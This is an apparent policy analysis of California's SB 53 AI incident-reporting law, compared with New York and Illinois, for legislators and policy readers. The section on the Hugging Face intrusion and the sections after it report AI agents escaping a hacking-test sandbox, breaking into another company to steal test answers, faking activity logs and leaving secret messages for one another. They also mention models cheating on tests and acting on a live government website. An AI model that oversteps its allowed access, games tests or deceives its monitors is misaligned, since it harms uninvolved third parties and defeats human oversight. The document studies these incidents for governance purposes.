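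The largest difference is in what counts as an event. The working group's example was any event that causes material harm to life, physical property or financial interests. If a patient died after a model recommended the wrong dose of a drug, that would be a material harm to life, but it would not be a critical safety incident under SB 53, because nobody lost control of the model and the risk was not catastrophic. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the working group's example. According to Sidhu and colleagues, a "serious incident" under the Act includes any malfunction that leads to a death or serious harm to property.

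Gailmard and colleagues intended voluntary reports to fill this gap, but SB 53's public reporting channel covers only the four kinds of critical safety incidents that developers must report. The patient's family could still submit a report through the portal, but Cal OES would have no duty to read it.

SB 53 also gives developers little reason to report beyond the threat of a fine. It keeps reports confidential, but Cal OES may send them to any appropriate state agency, and the law offers no safe harbor for honest disclosures, although the working group recommended one. A company's lawyers might well advise it to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly.

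It is unclear how well Cal OES can handle the reports it receives. SB 53 appropriated no money for the work. LawAI argues that Cal OES and the Attorney General need specialized expertise, and notes that Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. However, Cal OES has begun to hire people who know the subject, including Michael Chen, who contributed to a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53.

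### Who can widen the definition

The working group suggested letting the responsible agency widen the reporting criteria over time, but SB 53 gives no agency that power.

Cal OES receives the reports, but SB 53 authorizes it to adopt regulations only to designate equivalent federal standards. Reporting could widen if Cal OES designated a federal standard with a broader definition of an incident, because any developer that opted into that standard would have to meet it. But opting in would be voluntary, and a company has little reason to choose the stricter rule unless it must follow that rule anyway.

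The Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It can recommend changes to which companies and models SB 53 covers, but only the Legislature can make them. The review does not cover the definitions of "critical safety incident" and "catastrophic risk". Cities and counties cannot add their own requirements, because SB 53 overrides local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

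Newsom has since ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations for AI, as Kuang reported in September in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in a press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Regulations under some other law might create a separate duty to report, but a governor's order cannot change a definition in a statute.

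Revision therefore depends on legislators, who may have little information to guide them. Cal OES's annual report will cover only incidents that fit the current definition, and SB 53 does not require the office to recommend changes to that definition. Some of the people who wrote the California report seem to share this concern. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie report to which Chen contributed, says that California will need to "ensure that sufficient information on serious incidents is reported to the government". Its co-authors include Cuéllar, who co-led the working group and now works at Anthropic.

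### New York and Illinois

Two other states have adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident almost word for word. New York originally wrote a different definition for its RAISE Act, but switched to California's in an amending bill that the governor signed on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with a law that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes as largely modelled on the other two.

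Both states changed the procedure, however, as a comparison of SB 53 with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* makes clear:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for most provisions |
| Reports go to | Cal OES | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
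| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or reasonably believing, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| First annual report | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Maximum fine, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The "reasonable belief" standard, which SB 1047 also contained, matters as much as the shorter deadline. New York and Illinois also charge large frontier developers for the cost of running the system, and the two states' annual reports must include any recommended updates to the law. In New York, a company that follows a federal reporting standard instead of the state's must still send the state copies of its reports. Illinois requires annual independent audits of large developers' safety frameworks from 2028, similar to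 the audits Wiener removed from SB 53.

Because the definition is the same, the theft of a frontier model's weights is not reportable under any of the three laws until someone is hurt. New York may be able to change this without a new statute, because its office can adopt regulations to implement the RAISE Act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would serve safety and transparency. The office could not rewrite the definition of a critical safety incident, but it might be able to require reports of other events.

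## The Hugging Face intrusion and the proposals to widen reporting

The first serious test of SB 53's reporting duty came six months after it took effect. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts openly available AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that its own agents were responsible. It had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their usual safety filters turned off. Without being told to, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model left the test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

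### Incidents that require harm

Three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm that nobody has reported in this case. One of the three, unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Nobody has reported that anyone was hurt or that outsiders obtained the weights of OpenAI's models.

The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. SB 53 lists both among the ways a catastrophe could occur, but the known damage is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophic risk.

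The intrusion fits the ordinary meaning of "loss of control", but SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. Before the September 2025 rewrite, the intrusion would probably have been reportable, because the July 2025 text also covered a loss of control that caused financial damage, and Hugging Face presumably had to spend money on its response. Arnold and Llerena (2026) write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the models "imposed a real cost on an uninvolved third party".

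### The deception clause

The remaining category is deception, which a developer must report even if nobody has been harmed. The model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena think the intrusion may meet some of these conditions but doubt that it meets all.

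On deception, they point out that the agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and then tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But one could also say that the agents were only using every means available to solve the task. Public accounts in July did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, which matters because an agent that breaks a rule openly has not deceived anyone.

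SB 53's exclusion for tests probably does not apply. It covers only tests designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment, not to provoke models into deceiving the company or attacking a real business. The wording of the law contradicts KQED's report that SB 53 "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED also omitted deception when it described the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm. The exclusion appears only in the deception clause, so a developer would have to report a death from loss of control even if it happened during a test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, overlooked this when it later wrote that reportable incidents are those that happen outside an evaluation.

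Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability. They also argue that an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of a catastrophe. The first argument is strong, because "materially" would mean little if every more capable model satisfied it. The second is weaker, because this is the one kind of incident for which SB 53 does not require harm. The test is whether the agents' conduct showed that a catastrophe was noticeably more likely than people had thought. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it didn't, because the agents were only trying to pass a test. But they attacked a real company to pass it, and a model with a more dangerous task might do the same.

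Arnold and Llerena also criticize the clause as circular. Often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether the risk has increased, without the information a report is meant to provide.

### What the outside investigation found

OpenAI had given access to two AI research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a report on the incident in late August. Mission Local wrote that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Around 1,200 agents found the message board, and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

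The faked logs are strong evidence on the question about deception that Arnold and Llerena had to leave open. If OpenAI relied on those logs to monitor the agents, falsifying them was a clear case of deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring. The secret messages are weaker evidence, because agents can coordinate secretly without telling anyone anything false.

The remaining dispute is about catastrophic risk. The findings strengthen the case for reporting on this point too, since hundreds of agents that coordinate and falsify records are harder to control than one that takes a shortcut. They are not conclusive, because the agents' known aim was still to get the answers to a test. But after August, the argument that OpenAI had to report the intrusion is at least as good as the argument that it didn't have to.

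It is also unclear when the 15-day deadline would have started, because it runs from the day the developer discovers an incident. The investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, told Mission Local that there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it".

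### The state's position

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the Homeland Security Division at Cal OES, told a hearing of the Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The investigators had not yet published their findings. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That would be a good reason not to require a report when criminals steal an AI company's customer list, but it is less persuasive when the company's own model carried out the intrusion.

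Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and a court would then have to interpret the clause, so Cal OES's interpretation is not final. But a developer that is unsure whether to report will probably give weight to it.

OpenAI notified EU authorities of the incident, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara. KQED reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

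Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing, "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." She also said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's thresholds for an incident report when it passed, so a lack of reports would not prove that companies were breaking the law. Because reports are confidential and the first annual summary is not due until 2027, legislators cannot easily tell whether a company has had no incidents or has failed to report them.

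Newsom's office defended SB 53 by saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". This is misleading for incident reporting, because only the Legislature can change the definition of a critical safety incident.

### Would SB 1047 have applied?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, would have covered the intrusion because there were several ways to trigger the bill. Two of its four kinds of incident seem to fit, because the agents acted on their own in a way no user had requested and the controls on them failed. SB 1047 did not require an incident to involve injury or deception.

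SB 1047 did require that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This resembles the condition that makes SB 53's deception clause hard to satisfy, and OpenAI could have argued that the intrusion showed no such increase. But that argument would have been harder to make under SB 1047 than under SB 53, because the increase did not have to be "material", the damage threshold was half as high, and a reasonable belief that an incident had happened was enough to start the reporting period.

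Wiener is therefore probably right, though this is less certain than his statement suggests. He also had a political interest in the comparison because he was running for Congress. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that the work was unfinished.

### Wider triggers and fuller reports

Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report the events most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risk. These would include unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. At the very least, they say, developers should have to report theft of a model or loss of control, even if nobody has been harmed. Either deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a report would not depend on proving either.

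These triggers would easily cover the Hugging Face intrusion. The main objection is that they could cover too much. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every such attempt were reportable, Cal OES could receive many trivial reports, as the working group warned. Companies might also report none of them, if cheating is so common that it no longer counts as unexpected. The trade groups that complained of vague triggers in 2025 would have more reason to object to "unexpected" than to the current list.

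Arnold and Llerena respond that broad triggers are reasonable when a report is only a few lines long, but they also want reports to contain much more information. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they wanted to know several things that SB 53 does not require reports to include: how secure the test environment was, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and when it planned to resume testing.

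The proposals reconcile the two aims by separating the notice of an incident from the full account. A company could send a brief notice and provide the details once it had dealt with the problem, or when officials asked for them. Only the most severe events would need a rapid response, and companies could cover the others in periodic reports. This is sensible, but the agency would still have to decide which notices to follow up.

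Arnold and Llerena would also give the agency investigative powers and a narrow authority to make rules about what companies must report. The agency could then drop reporting requirements for types of incident it already understood well and add requirements for new types. This approach is close to the working group's advice to start narrow and revise. It would also put a good deal of trust in Cal OES, which had just read the existing definition as excluding the Hugging Face intrusion.

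In its brief, GovAI goes further than Arnold and Llerena on investigations. It recommends that independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, and that the law specify what data developers must preserve for them. The limits OpenAI placed on METR and Redwood show why this could matter. GovAI also recommends requiring developers to report near misses, a question the working group had left open, and testing safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly.

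The case for a safe harbor became stronger in November, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Other developers may conclude that they risk a lawsuit if they disclose incidents. But a safe harbor broad enough to reassure them could prevent the state from holding a careless company responsible, so its terms would need to be narrow.

None of these changes would help much with incidents involving smaller models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that AI models anyone can download and run could power a worm, a program that spreads from one device to another. The models could also let the worm adapt as it spread. Matias and Zhang consider this more worrying than the OpenAI incident and call for independent incident reporting that is not limited to frontier developers.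 When no company operates the model, it is hard to see who would have to file a report, so independent reporting would probably have to rely on victims and outside researchers.

### OpenAI's request

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for signs of trouble, such as hacking or gaining access to confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

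A duty to monitor would fix a weakness in SB 53, which does not generally require companies to look for incidents. In this case the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI realized where it came from. But a company that detected and recorded an intrusion like this one would still have no duty to report it to the state unless the definition of a reportable incident also changed.

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specializes in AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies. OpenAI has said that its new safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Smaller developers would find such costs harder to bear. In 2025, OpenAI argued that early-stage companies often could not absorb the cost of regulation.

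The strength of this objection depends on which companies would have to comply. If the new requirements applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, like SB 53's existing duty to publish a safety framework, they would not burden small competitors. Kimura also accepted that more advanced models might need these protections even if OpenAI benefited from the rules. The objection is weaker against wider reporting, because a short report costs far less than continuous monitoring.

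### The governor's order and the November reports

On 18 September, Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed the Government Operations Agency, in consultation with Cal OES, to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The agency had to consider, among other changes, updating the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large frontier developers had recently reported.

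The order thus treats the Hugging Face intrusion as something the law should cover. Neither the order nor SB 53 defines "loss of control", and a definition modelled on the incidents of 2026 might miss a new kind of incident. Under such a definition, for example, a model that gave a user dangerous help while staying within its developer's systems might not count as out of control.

The Carnegie Endowment's November report on carrying out SB 53 supports fuller reporting, though in more general terms. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents like those of 2026 to become more frequent and consequential. They include how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Triage would matter more if the state widened its reporting triggers, because it would receive more reports. Cuéllar finished his work on the report before he joined Anthropic, which would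 have to follow any new rules.

The state released its own recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 18 November. They include expanding the reporting of AI safety incidents to government agencies and cutting the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story republished by Lost Coast Outpost. They also include extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, who may know about incidents that a company has not reported.

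A 48-hour deadline would be stricter than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Companies can fairly object that they may know very little after two days and need their engineers to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena had argued in July that a more relaxed schedule could work for many events, including this one. The objection would be weak if the first report could stay as short as it is now, since SB 53 already lets developers amend it, but stronger if the state also demanded the detailed accounts that Arnold and Llerena want. The wider definition matters more than the faster deadline, because a deadline has no effect on incidents that companies don't have to report.

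The recommendations were popular with advocates of AI regulation. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes praise from LawAI and the Secure AI Project, but it draws on the governor's announcements, so it is a poor guide to opponents' views. Lost Coast Outpost reported that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised prompt legislation on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".

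### New bills and a federal process

California legislators introduced several AI bills when they returned to Sacramento on 7 December. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to model development. Extending the rules to development would not alone make an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face reportable. SB 53 already covers incidents involving internal use, and the obstacle to reporting the intrusion was the law's definition of a critical safety incident.

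Bonta and Senator Josh Becker introduced another bill, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would require independent verification of monthly safety reports from the largest AI developers. The state could learn from these reports about problems that fall short of a critical safety incident, if the bill required companies to include them. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) summarizes the wider package as a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, stronger human oversight, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans, and does not mention incident reporting in that summary.

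Any change may take a while. California bills usually take effect in the January after they pass, unless two-thirds of legislators approve an urgency clause (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would therefore apply from January 2028.

A federal reporting process might arrive sooner. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. A White House task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design the reporting process, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026).

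If Cal OES accepted that process as a substitute for reporting under SB 53, the federal government might hear about incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion while California did not.
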